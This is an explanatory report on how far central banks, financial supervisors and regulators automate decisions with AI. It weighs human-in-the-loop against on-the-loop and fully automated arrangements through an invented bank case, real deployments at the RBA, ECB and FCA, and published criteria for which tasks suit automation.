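# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated decisions in economic policy and financial supervision

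## Where can a person stand in an official decision?

Central banks, financial supervisors and benefits agencies make decisions that bind other people, such as what a loan costs or whether a family receives support. Many of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, screen files, draft texts and recommend measures. Economists, lawyers and officials disagree about whether AI should only assist the officials who decide or should also make certain decisions and carry them out.

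An official decision usually involves several steps. Officials collect and interpret figures, propose a measure, sign it, send it out and, ideally, check afterwards whether it worked. This sequence is the decision pipeline, and a person can take part at any step.

### What the institutions decide

A central bank manages a country's money. Its best-known decision is what interest rate to set on its dealings with commercial banks, which affects mortgages, business loans and eventually prices. At the largest central banks, a committee votes on that rate about eight times a year. A central bank also lends to banks that run short of cash. In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jón Daníelsson (2025) counts financial stability and monetary policy as its core functions.

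A bank supervisor checks whether banks are sound and obey the rules. Its staff read the figures banks must file, visit the banks and question their managers. They can order a bank to hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), keep more cash on hand or stop paying dividends. The supervisor is a department of the central bank in some countries and a separate authority in others.

A benefits agency decides which people qualify for unemployment, disability or housing support, how much they get, when payments stop and whether the state claims money back. In a large country it makes millions of these decisions a year, and each one matters mostly to a single household.

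Microprudential supervision checks whether individual firms are sound, for example whether a bank can pay its depositors. Macroprudential policy aims to prevent or contain crises of the financial system as a whole. These aims can conflict. A bank that is short of cash does well to sell some bonds, but if fifty banks do so in the same week, bond prices fall and all fifty may end up worse off. Macroprudential authorities therefore set system-wide requirements, for instance that all banks build up extra capital in good years.

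What a machine can do depends partly on whether the task is to supervise single firms or the whole financial system. Daníelsson observes that supervisors know the rulebook for single firms and that it hardly changes over the period in which they work, while the rulebook for the whole system changes, most of all in severe crises. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) add that crises are rare and each one is unlike the last, which makes it hard for machine learning to learn from them. An authority that does both jobs might reasonably give AI a different role in each.

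### One case, from report to review

Supervisors often judge a bank's liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand, by dividing its easily sold assets by the cash it would lose in thirty days of stress. The international minimum for this ratio is 100%. Last quarter Northmoor Bank, an invented lender, had 7.0 billion in such assets against 5.0 billion in expected outflows, a ratio of 140%. This quarter the assets are down to 5.4 billion and the ratio is 108%. Northmoor has broken no rule, but it has lost most of its margin in three months.

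The pipeline begins with data, when the quarterly report arrives and software checks that the figures add up. In the analysis stage, a model compares Northmoor with its own past and with similar banks, and flags it. The recommendation is a draft order for daily liquidity reports and a ratio of at least 120% within sixty days. At the decision stage, the authority adopts, changes or drops the order. In the action stage, the order goes to the bank, and a person or software follows up on the deadlines. A review some months later covers whether Northmoor recovered and whether the flag was right. Northmoor may also contest the order.

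Some authorities already use AI for the early part of this work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 financial authorities for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Of the 89 to which the question applied, 15 were piloting or had deployed AI for solvency and liquidity risk.

### Approving, monitoring, auditing

With a human in the loop, no order reaches Northmoor until an official approves it. She reads the flag and the draft, then looks for relevant facts that could not have been in the model's data. She might call the bank's treasurer and learn that Northmoor spent the cash on a portfolio of loans, and that a 900 million bond sale settling next week would lift the ratio to 126%. She can sign the order, amend its terms or refuse it. Departing from the system's recommendation is called an override. If she is ill or has forty other flags that morning, no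 order goes out, whether or not one is warranted.

If she is on the loop instead, the system issues the order by itself at nine o'clock and shows it on her screen. She monitors a stream of such orders and can stop or reverse any of them. If she does nothing, the order now stands, whereas before it would have been held back. Reversing an order does not undo all its effects. If Northmoor sold bonds at a loss at ten to raise its ratio, withdrawing the order at noon does not bring them back.

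In a fully automated pipeline, no official handles Northmoor's case. Officials choose the data, the thresholds and the measures that the system may impose before it runs, and later audit a sample of the year's orders. If the audit shows that the model misjudges banks that have just bought a loan portfolio, officials can correct it for future cases, but too late to help Northmoor.

An agency can also mix these arrangements case by case. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, says that an automated system for welfare eligibility should recognise files that do not fit its criteria and hand them to a person. This might happen, for example, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The arrangement works only if the system recognises such files. The supervisor warns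 that systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, so a designer has to build the handover in.

Writers use "human in the loop" in different ways. Daníelsson uses it when AI assists and the human makes all the decisions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls that "human support" and reserves "human in the loop" for systems that act once a person has approved. Under both definitions, nothing takes effect without the person. But an official who approves a finished draft may think only about the draft, whereas she would have to think about the supervised bank if she chose the measure herself.

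Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over what the system is for. This is a governance role, and the board of a supervisory authority could hold it over a pipeline that handles individual cases without human involvement. For individual cases, they base the human role on risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are high or medium and on the loop where they are low. An order to a bank would presumably count as high-stakes.

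World Bank staff take a stricter view of supervision in their contribution to the Cambridge report. They write that supervisors must keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain the reasons for them. The official on the loop could just about claim final authority because she can withdraw any order, but it is harder to see how she could explain an order she never studied.

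### Automation by stage and by degree

The three arrangements described so far differ in who releases the order. A model from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, makes finer distinctions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* as an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) applies the split to office work, where automation may mean a dashboard at the gathering stage, a search for patterns in large volumes of data at the analysis stage, and a tool that recommends a course of action at the decision stage.

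Each stage can have its own degree of automation. The usual scale has ten levels and fits the decision stage best:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
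| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and determines by itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A human in the loop corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 5, and a human on the loop to levels 6 and 7. From level 8 upwards, people are less and less involved in individual cases.

The level of automation can differ between stages. As *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out, a system can carry out its user's decision at level 10 but only suggest, at level 4, what the user might conclude from the data. At Northmoor's supervisor, for example, software could collect and check the report unattended, a model could compute the risk, and an official could choose the measure from a suggestion. Once she had signed, the order, reporting forms and reminders would go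 out automatically.

AI replaces this official at the data stage, assists her at the decision stage, and replaces her again after she signs. Someone who says that AI "only assists" at the authority and someone who says that it has "taken over" may therefore be describing different stages of the same pipeline.

Some evidence suggests that the stages of a decision should be automated to different degrees. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) draws on earlier research and concludes that automating information gathering, analysis and implementation brings more benefits, fewer problems and greater acceptance than automating the decision itself. It also reports that the more complex a task is, the less it suits full automation. These are general tendencies across many kinds of work and were not derived from bank supervision.

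The stages also overlap. Suppose the model ranks 400 banks and the official has time to open the files of only the top ten. The ranking in effect determines that nobody will act on the other 390, although formally the model only did the analysis and the official made the decision. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, accept that stage models of this sort may fail to describe how such operators behave, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and real life. The four stages are more useful for identifying where software is used in a decision than for predicting how the official will respond to it.

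The stages also fit government imperfectly. They combine recommendation and decision, which the law keeps well apart, into a single decision stage. They also leave out review, which matters to a bank or a claimant who can appeal.

### Tasks, posts and authority

"Replace" is ambiguous in another way, because software can take over a task, a post or the authority to decide. Checking that Northmoor's figures add up is a task, and the analyst who used to do it may spend the time on something else. A post disappears when software has taken over so many of its tasks that the agency stops filling it. The authority to decide is the power to make decisions that bind the bank.

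The number of staff and their authority to decide can change separately. A supervisor could cut its liquidity team from eight people to three and still require the head of department to sign every order. It could also keep all eight but let the system issue the orders and have the team audit them, which would move the authority to decide individual cases to a machine.

The roles people hold in a decision are connected over time. Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and Daníelsson warns that it can hollow out junior posts in risk and operations and so weaken the capacity for oversight. His warning is about banks, but it seems to apply to supervisors too, since officials usually learn to judge draft orders by writing their own and making mistakes.

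A person's formal authority over a decision can differ from their actual control. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Sometimes they lack the power to intervene. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it.

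*How financial authorities can take advantage of artificial intelligence*, an article on the economics site VoxEU, describes a subtler route, in which a system that only gives advice might act to remove the risk that people make inferior choices, and so become a "shadow decision-maker". Northmoor's official could sign every order without deciding any of them, even without automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking). The law has its own tests for whether such a signature counts as human involvement.

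### Rules, models and agents

Three kinds of software could be used in Northmoor's case. The simplest is a fixed rule that requires daily reports if the ratio falls below 110%. The 110% is a trigger, a threshold that people set in advance and that sets off an action when it is crossed. Northmoor, at 108%, gets the order, but a bank at 110.5% does not, however fast it is losing cash. Anyone can read the rule and work out beforehand what it will do. The rule contains no AI, but it can run without a person handling the case, which is why the EDPS counts programmed logic of this kind as automated decision-making. Officials used all their discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful decisions, when they chose 110%.

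In a learned model, an algorithm finds the rule. Developers give it past reports from banks that later ran into trouble and from banks that did not, and it works out which combinations of figures distinguish the two groups. For Northmoor, the result might be a 31% chance of a cash shortage within six months. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which works on suptech, the technology that supervisors use in their own work, explains that such algorithms develop their own rules from the data and that a supervisor may not readily understand them. A learned model can flag the bank at 110.5% whose cash is running down, but its results are much harder to challenge. Someone still has to set the probability at which the authority acts, so the model is often combined with a trigger.

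An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent asked to find out why Northmoor's liquidity fell and to prepare a response might pull old filings, search the news, send the bank's treasurer questions and draft the order. In *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector*, the Jersey Financial Services Commission asks firms for stronger controls where AI can take actions, start workflows or use tools without real-time human approval.

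The type of system doesn't determine where the person stands. A fixed rule can produce drafts for an official to sign, and a learned model can issue orders alone. But an agent makes it harder to say what a human in the loop has to approve. Northmoor learns from the letter to the treasurer that its supervisor is worried, and an official who approves only the final order doesn't see the case until after that letter has been sent.

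## What does AI do in policy institutions today?

Northmoor is invented, but real authorities have automated their pipelines in a similar way, using a lot of software at the data stage and people at the decision stage. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks, described this work to the G20 governments in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025). The report cites a late 2024 survey in which 33% of central banks were discussing AI for their own use extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. These figures measure only how much central banks discuss AI, so they don't show which steps the software performs or whether anyone checks the result.

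### Data and forecasts

Central banks receive enormous data files that contain some errors. To find them, several use an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and notes which records are isolated after only a few splits. The BIS sees benefits in a two-step routine in which the model flags suspicious records by itself, then experts review them and their corrections go back into the algorithm. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks, has adapted the method to the transactions behind its benchmark for overnight borrowing. Under the two-step routine, experts have the final say on every record the model flags, but nobody has to check the records it passes.

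The Bank of Canada used to receive payments data on hard drives, which took one to two weeks. Automated pipelines now load most of the data, though staff still verify it (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*). The bank also has an AI pipeline in full operation that detects anomalies in the figures financial institutions file. A separate bot, which follows fixed rules and uses no AI, files payment and settlement documents with 99.5% accuracy and has freed about 1.25 person-years of staff time.

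Economists use AI largely to assess the current state of the economy. Official figures on wages or output come out late, so central banks produce nowcasts, which estimate the current quarter from whatever data already exist. Machine learning lets them use text as well. In one application, a model finds social media posts about prices and classifies them as pointing to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance indicates what people expect. The BIS retrained general language models on central bankers' speeches and papers, which raised their accuracy in parsing monetary terminology from 50–60% to about 90%. In Kenya, the central bank's research department uses AI to give the Monetary Policy Committee a near-real-time picture of the economy, according to allAfrica's *CBK Explores Use of Ai Agents in Banking Operations*, but the committee still sets the rate.

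Forecasts from language models are hard to evaluate. *AI and the Fed* (Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports that these models have sometimes beaten traditional inflation forecasts, but that confirming this will take time. If a model was trained on newspapers from 2022, an accurate forecast of that year's inflation doesn't show that it could have predicted it in advance. A fair test needs either data from after the model's training ended or a model trained only on text that existed when each forecast would have been made. The same difficulty affects attempts to simulate panels of forecasters or rate-setting committees.

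### Twenty-two thousand business interviews

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) has measured what one text tool adds. Since 2001 its staff have held about 22,000 interviews with firms and other organisations, asking how demand, hiring, wages and prices have changed and what they expect next. Staff write up each interview, in about 1,200 words in recent years, and score the reported changes from −5 to +5. If a senior official wanted to know what construction firms had been saying about costs, someone had to go through the notes by hand.

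Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) describe the replacement in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*. Every night the system collects new notes and splits them into paragraphs. One language model estimates how likely each paragraph is to concern each of 14 topics, such as wages or supply chains. A second scores the paragraph's tone from −1 to +1, and further routines extract figures, such as the pay rise a firm reports. The topic model is small by current standards, at around 400 million parameters, because it has to run inside the bank's secure systems. The tone model learned from financial news that people had labelled by its likely effect on a company's share price. Analysts need to know that it treats faster wage growth as good news.

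Gray and colleagues then tested whether the interviews improve nowcasts of wage growth, over 39 quarters from 2015 to 2024. The RBA's existing model used four predictors: past wage growth, two measures of slack in the labour market and inflation expectations. Gray and colleagues added 22 indicators from the interviews, along with each indicator's value from the previous quarter, for a total of 48 predictors. They had only 36 quarters of data to estimate the first nowcast. With more predictors than quarters, ordinary regression can fit almost any data, and its nowcast error rose to more than eleven times that of the existing model. The lasso deals with this by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The larger λ is, the more coefficients fall to exactly zero.

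| Nowcast of quarterly wage growth | Typical error before the pandemic (percentage points) | Typical error, 2015–2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Same predictors, with lasso | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Interview indicators added, with lasso | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| Nowcast published by RBA staff | 0.069 | 0.133 |

Over the full period the error fell by 20%. The lasso alone accounts for about 5%, and the interviews for the rest. Before the pandemic, though, most of the improvement came from better statistics. The interviews helped most when the economy was changing fast. For the year to September 2022, the existing model put wage growth at 2.7%, but it was actually 3.4%. With the interview indicators, the error would have been about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.7.

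The staff did better still over the full period. Their published nowcasts started from a model and added interview messages and judgement, so the result doesn't show how well people would do without a model. Gray and colleagues trace the staff's lead to the first half of 2020, and without those months the two methods are about equal. Two quarters are not much evidence, but they were the ones when past data were least useful and, arguably, when policymakers most needed a good estimate. The machine's text-based nowcast also used human judgement, since one of the predictors the lasso selected every time was the score that interviewers assign by hand for expected wage growth.

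The RBA's Monetary Policy Board sets the interest rate. The governor, Michele Bullock, said in September 2025 that the bank does not use AI to formulate or set monetary policy or any other policy. In *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, she said the interview tool enhances expert judgement and does not replace it. The bank had also begun testing a chatbot that answers staff questions using nearly 20,000 of its own analytical documents from the past 40 years.

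Even with this division of labour, a committee sees the economy partly through what the software has selected. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) discusses the ECB, where AI helps to collect, clean and analyse data, and asks who remains accountable for a decision if AI increasingly shapes the information behind it.

Chapman and colleagues propose an AI strategy for the Bank of Canada, though the views are their own, not the bank's. They would buy commercial tools for office work and develop economic tools with other central banks, because the market for these is too small to interest software companies. One idea is a consortium that trains a language model on its members' internal papers. Because monetary policy decisions are infrequent and the stakes are high, they care more about being able to trace how a model reached its result than about speed. They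 also see a problem with training junior economists, who have learned how data and models work by running routine updates. These are the tasks AI can most easily take over, so managers would have to plan longer analytical projects for them instead.

### Which Federal Reserve tasks could AI speed up?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson matched its jobs to a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks, which gave them 7,820 tasks in 360 occupations. They then used a fixed prompt to classify each task by whether a tool based on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality.

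| Could the tool halve the time? | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 5,290 |
| Only with additional software | 0.5 | 1,197 |
| Yes, if it can process images | 0.75 | 14 |
| Yes, by itself | 1 | 1,319 |

About two thirds of the tasks had no exposure to AI. Average exposure was low in 179 occupations, typically those that require physical presence or personal contact, and high or very high in 87. Economists scored 0.807 and proofreaders 0.818 on a scale where the most exposed occupation gets 1.

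The scores measure how much time a tool might save. They do not separate tasks AI would assist with from those it would take over, so they do not show that the Fed could do without economists as easily as without proofreaders. If economists could write reports in half the time, the Fed could produce twice as many reports or employ fewer economists. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson on the whole expect more output rather than fewer economists, and they write that people will keep ultimate responsibility. The task scores neither support nor contradict this view of how the Fed will organise itself.

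Their estimate of working hours also needs some care. They give each Reserve Bank an average exposure of between 0.52 and 0.55 and multiply it by staff hours, so 1.17 million of the 2.21 million hours spent on open market operations (the Fed's trading in securities) count as "AI-augmentable". But the published occupation scores are relative to the most exposed occupation. The plain average over all 7,820 tasks is only about 0.25, and the mix of jobs at each bank may not explain the whole difference. A task also counts as augmentable once AI halves the time it takes, so an augmentable hour is not a whole hour saved. On the other hand, the analysis dates from July 2025 and language models have improved a great deal since, so some of the 5,290 tasks would presumably score higher today.

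Supervision takes up 29.5% of the Reserve Banks' spending, almost three times the share of monetary policy, so if AI saves labour at central banks, much of the saving could come from bank examiners' work.

### Reading for supervisors

Examiners spend much of their time on documents, and their AI tools help with this work. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson list five at the ECB: Athena analyses text, GABI handles large data sets, NAVI maps complicated ownership structures, Heimdall helps check the people who manage banks, and Medusa streamlines reports on banks' internal models. Another system turns a supervisor's plain-language question into code that retrieves the figures. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, describes digital tools as a way to make supervision more efficient, effective and risk-based.

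None of these five tools, as described, issues an order to a bank. Formally, the ECB's Supervisory Board drafts a binding decision and its Governing Council adopts it by not objecting, a procedure that predates automation in supervision.

Some tools elsewhere contribute more directly to decisions. The Federal Reserve's LEX finds relevant passages in millions of files, which mostly saves reading time. The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM identifies borrowers on whom lenders have probably understated their losses, and supervisors then decide whether to require the lender to set aside more money. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority uses a tool to search thousands of transcripts of banks' calls with investors for signs of emerging risk.

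A BIS experiment called Project Aurora suggests how much a learned model might improve on fixed rules. Banks mostly look for money laundering with rules that raise an alert when, say, a cash deposit exceeds a certain size, and it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the alerts to be false. Aurora's models analyzed networks of payments across several banks. They found up to three times as many complex schemes and reduced false alerts by up to 80%. However, the transactions were synthetic, and real criminals would adapt to the models.

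Adoption is still uneven, as the Cambridge figures on solvency and liquidity risk showed. In another survey, cited by the BIS, supervisors mainly use generative AI to automate certain supervisory processes and to assess financial risk. Central banks say the main barriers are a shortage of skills and the difficulty of addressing AI's risks, and they worry most about privacy, cyber security and bias. Nearly nine in ten central banks say recruitment has become harder.

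The shortage of skills affects the oversight of AI as well as its adoption. Chapman and colleagues summarise a World Bank publication on risk-based supervision that recommends explainable models, regular audits for bias and accuracy, and clear lines of accountability. They point out that such tests require deep in-house technical expertise. An authority that turns to AI because it cannot hire enough specialists may therefore lack the people to check the AI.

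### The FCA's first responder

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further than most in announcing its plans for AI. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and is preparing to oversee about 60,000 more for money laundering. Its 2026/27 budget keeps staff numbers flat. After testing generative AI on documents that firms submit, the FCA is introducing it in supervision and in authorisations, where the regulator decides whether a firm may operate. It promises that its people will remain "at the heart of decision-making".

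The FCA described increasingly ambitious uses of AI over the year. In June its chief executive said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) placed the agents alongside supervisory judgement and linked them to catching market abuse faster. By October the FCA planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a plan for the first responder to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, so that human supervisors can concentrate on more complex work.

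EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that Rathi has also suggested agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists continue to make the difficult judgements. This leaves open who would make the easy judgements about those 9,000 firms, and who would decide which judgements are easy. If an agent only sorts alerts for a supervisor, she is in the loop for anything that follows. If it writes to a firm, as the agent did to Northmoor's treasurer, and asks for an explanation, it has already acted.

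Britain's competition authority uses a tool that scans public tenders for patterns that suggest bid-rigging, and it is developing AI agents to detect harm to consumers. The authority says such technology complements its legal and economic analysis and does not replace it.

### Drafting and deleting regulations

The US executive branch has used AI to review federal regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to search some 200,000 regulations for those the law no longer required. An internal presentation estimated that about half could be eliminated, based mostly on the tool's analysis, with some feedback from staff. At the housing department, the tool had reportedly processed more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said it had misread the law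 in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

Wired had reported in April that housing officials received the AI's recommendations in a spreadsheet and had to justify any objections, after which the results would go to the department's lawyers. Officials had less to write if they agreed, which is a considerable incentive to agree when there are a thousand rows to review.

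The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules, ProPublica reported in January 2026. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and staff would check and complete the draft. The department's general counsel wanted rules that were "good enough", and the goal was to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in thirty days. The usual steps of US rule-making would still follow, including public comment and adoption by an official with the authority to issue the rule.

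Like the central banks, these agencies have an official approve the final output, but they give that official much less information to check it against. An RBA economist who doubts the wage nowcast can consult the interview notes and four other predictors. A lawyer who receives a finished rule has to reconstruct the choices in it, such as which exemptions to grant, before she can question them.

### Where case-by-case approval has already gone

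Several steps already run without anyone approving each case. Software tags the RBA's interview notes overnight, loads the Bank of Canada's payments data and files its settlement documents. Screening tools check tenders and regulatory returns and pass on only what looks unusual. A person can easily correct most errors later. Cases that a screening tool misses are an exception, because no official knows there is anything to correct.

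In practice, committees and senior officials make the decisions at central banks, which largely matches what the banks say in public. But few of their statements prohibit AI from making decisions. Bullock's is the firmest, but it describes only what the RBA does now and doesn't rule out a change later. The FCA promises to keep people at the heart of decision-making, but a supervisor who monitors an AI agent without approving its actions in advance could satisfy that promise. World Bank staff insist that supervisors keep final authority, but their advice is not binding.

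The BIS expects central banks to use AI first as a "copilot" for staff, and advises the banks to prepare for agents that take over narrowly defined tasks. Payments and data management are likely places to start. Chapman and colleagues envisage agents that check incoming payments data and adjust the processing on their own, while people handle ambiguous cases. Kenya's central bank is also considering agents for payments. Its director of research says it is "going slowly" and will keep human oversight of decisions.

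## Which decisions suit automation?

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) propose six questions for judging whether a financial authority should leave a task to software. Is there enough data to learn from? Do the rules stay fixed, or does the authority rewrite them as events unfold (the criterion they call mutability)? Can anyone give the system clear objectives? Can one official decide, or must a committee or several institutions agree? Can anyone assign responsibility if something goes wrong? And would a mistake have small, manageable or catastrophic consequences?

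The paper's question about responsibility mainly concerns private firms, which could blame their AI for misconduct. Danielsson (2024), in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, puts it more broadly and asks about mistakes of any kind. The two economists rate seven groups of tasks:

| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objectives | Who decides | Responsibility | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
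| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Hardly | Clear | One body | Mostly clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | One body | Clear | Moderate |
| Crime, terrorism | Limited | Hardly | Mostly clear | Several | Moderately clear | Moderate |
| Attacks by foreign states | Limited | Fully | Complex | Several, across borders | Moderately clear | Very severe |
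| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Mostly one body | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Complex | Several | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Several, across borders | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

These ratings are judgements, with no weights or pass mark. The order isn't strict. The failure of a small bank ranks below attacks by foreign states, though it is rated easier on five criteria and no harder on the sixth. The ranking is clearer at the extremes. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI outperforms people in compliance, standard supervision and risk management, but could misdirect policymakers in macroprudential policy or even destabilise the system.

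The reasoning goes back to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2021), which describes the ideal task for AI as one with a single decision-maker, a known goal, fixed rules and a limited set of moves. The board game Go comes close. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play it better than any human in less than 48 hours by playing against itself, which worked because each side's only goal is to win. A system can't train for a banking crisis that way unless somebody first specifies what depositors, rival banks and ministers want, and their goals may be different in the next crisis.

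### A fraud screen, a failed bank and a global crisis

If an authority screens ten million payments a month, one in a thousand is fraudulent, and most frauds eventually come to light, it has close to 10,000 new examples of fraud a month to learn from. Fraudsters change their methods, but the new methods show up in the next month's data. The objective is clear enough to write as a formula. If delaying an honest payment costs about 5 euros and a fraudulent one would lose 1,000, the authority should hold any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds roughly 0.5%. One official could order the hold, the authority is responsible for it, and a payment held by mistake can go out the next morning. The authority could reasonably let software hold payments by itself while staff hear complaints and audit a sample. The rating "small" for the cost of mistakes seems to refer to the financial system, though,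 since the cost isn't small for a family that can't pay its rent because its account is frozen.

When a small bank fails, the authority has to wind it up or find it a new owner, a process known as resolution. Suppose the bank owes insured depositors 2.0 billion and its assets would fetch 1.7 billion. If the deposit insurer pays everyone out and sells the assets, it loses 0.3 billion. If it instead pays a competitor 0.2 billion to take over both the deposits and the assets, it saves 0.1 billion. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could compare many such options and find the cheapest. There are few past failures to learn from, but this calculation depends more on the bank's own books. The objective is also clear, and mostly one body decides.

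The weak point is the assumption that the bank is small. If depositors at three similar lenders start withdrawing their money over the same weekend, the case belongs in the row for severe market turmoil, where objectives are complex and several institutions have to agree. Software that minimises the insurer's loss would still recommend the cheapest sale, though minimising that loss may no longer be the right aim. An official should therefore make the choice, with the software's cost estimates available to her.

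Decisions in a global crisis are unsuited to automation by almost every criterion. Governments change the law during the crisis, as Switzerland did to resolve Credit Suisse. Protecting depositors may mean handing losses to taxpayers, and rescuing a bank's business at home may mean abandoning its customers abroad. Ministers take charge because only they have the legitimacy to redistribute money on that scale. They also work out what they want as they go, in meetings where people share previously confidential information. These meetings sometimes produce new measures. In 1992 Sweden's central bank came up with splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a bad bank, which a system choosing among earlier remedies could not have selected. Wrong choices are also very expensive, since the direct costs of a crisis can reach several trillion dollars.

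AI can still help in such a crisis, for instance by running scenarios for the people handling it. The case for automatic crisis lending rests instead on how quickly money leaves banks.

### One crisis year in 43

A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, according to a database by Laeven and Valencia that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. That is more than 2% of years, over twenty times the fraud rate in the example above. But the fraud screen processes thousands of frauds a month, whereas a country with 43 years of good records has one crisis year to learn from. Pooling all 38 OECD countries would give about 38 crisis years, but many of them would come from the same few years after 2007, so there would be far fewer than 38 independent examples.

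False alarms make matters worse. Suppose a model detects nine in ten crisis years and gives a false alarm in one in ten quiet years. In 430 annual observations from different countries, ten of them crisis years, it would catch nine crises and raise 42 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in five would be right, so an authority that made banks cut their lending at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

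Machine learning seems to improve such warnings. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, cite evidence that AI can predict financial crises more precisely, but they doubt that the advantage extends to unprecedented crises. They see every serious crisis as partly unprecedented. All involve heavy borrowing, a rush for cash under stress and too little knowledge of who owes what, but the details differ, partly because supervisors guard against a repeat of the last crisis.

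Before 2008, banks packaged sub-prime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, into securities and kept the slices whose risk they modelled worst. Nobody had an overview of the whole market. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, add that the data needed to spot the danger did not exist, and that the law kept authorities from combining much of the data that did exist. A better algorithm would not have made up for the missing data. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics sees the same weakness in today's monitoring, which relies on past performance and so can miss new risks.

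### When people react to the measure

Even ample data can mislead an authority that acts on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1974 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Suppose banks whose capital equals at least 5% of their assets have rarely failed, so a supervisor makes 5% the minimum. A bank with 4 billion in capital and 100 billion in assets has a ratio of 4%. It could raise another billion from its owners, or it could replace 20 billion of its assets with derivatives, contracts whose value follows those assets, if the rule doesn't count them. Replacing the assets would raise its ratio to 5% (4 divided by 80) without changing its risk, and a model trained on the old data would rate the bank as safe.

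Daníelsson and Uthemann expect AI to help firms find such substitutes. Banks found them without AI before 2008, when the reported capital of institutions that later failed showed no sign of trouble. Automating supervision could also make the problem worse. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that a machine needs a precise objective, which makes it easier to game than human regulators, who can stay vague about what they will tolerate.

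Robert Lucas argued more broadly in 1976 that people base their decisions partly on current policy, so a pattern in their past behaviour may not survive a change of policy. He applied this to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Suppose the records show 6% unemployment in years with 2% inflation and 5% unemployment in years with 4% inflation. A government that wants 5% unemployment might aim for 4% inflation. This may work at first, because prices rise faster than agreed wages and firms hire more people. Then workers come to expect 4% inflation and ask for pay rises to match. Hiring falls back, and the country ends up with 6% unemployment and 4% inflation, a combination that was not in the records.

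The same applies to bank rescues. Once an authority has saved one bank's creditors, the next bank's creditors may stay calm when the data predict a run, or they may already have lent more recklessly.

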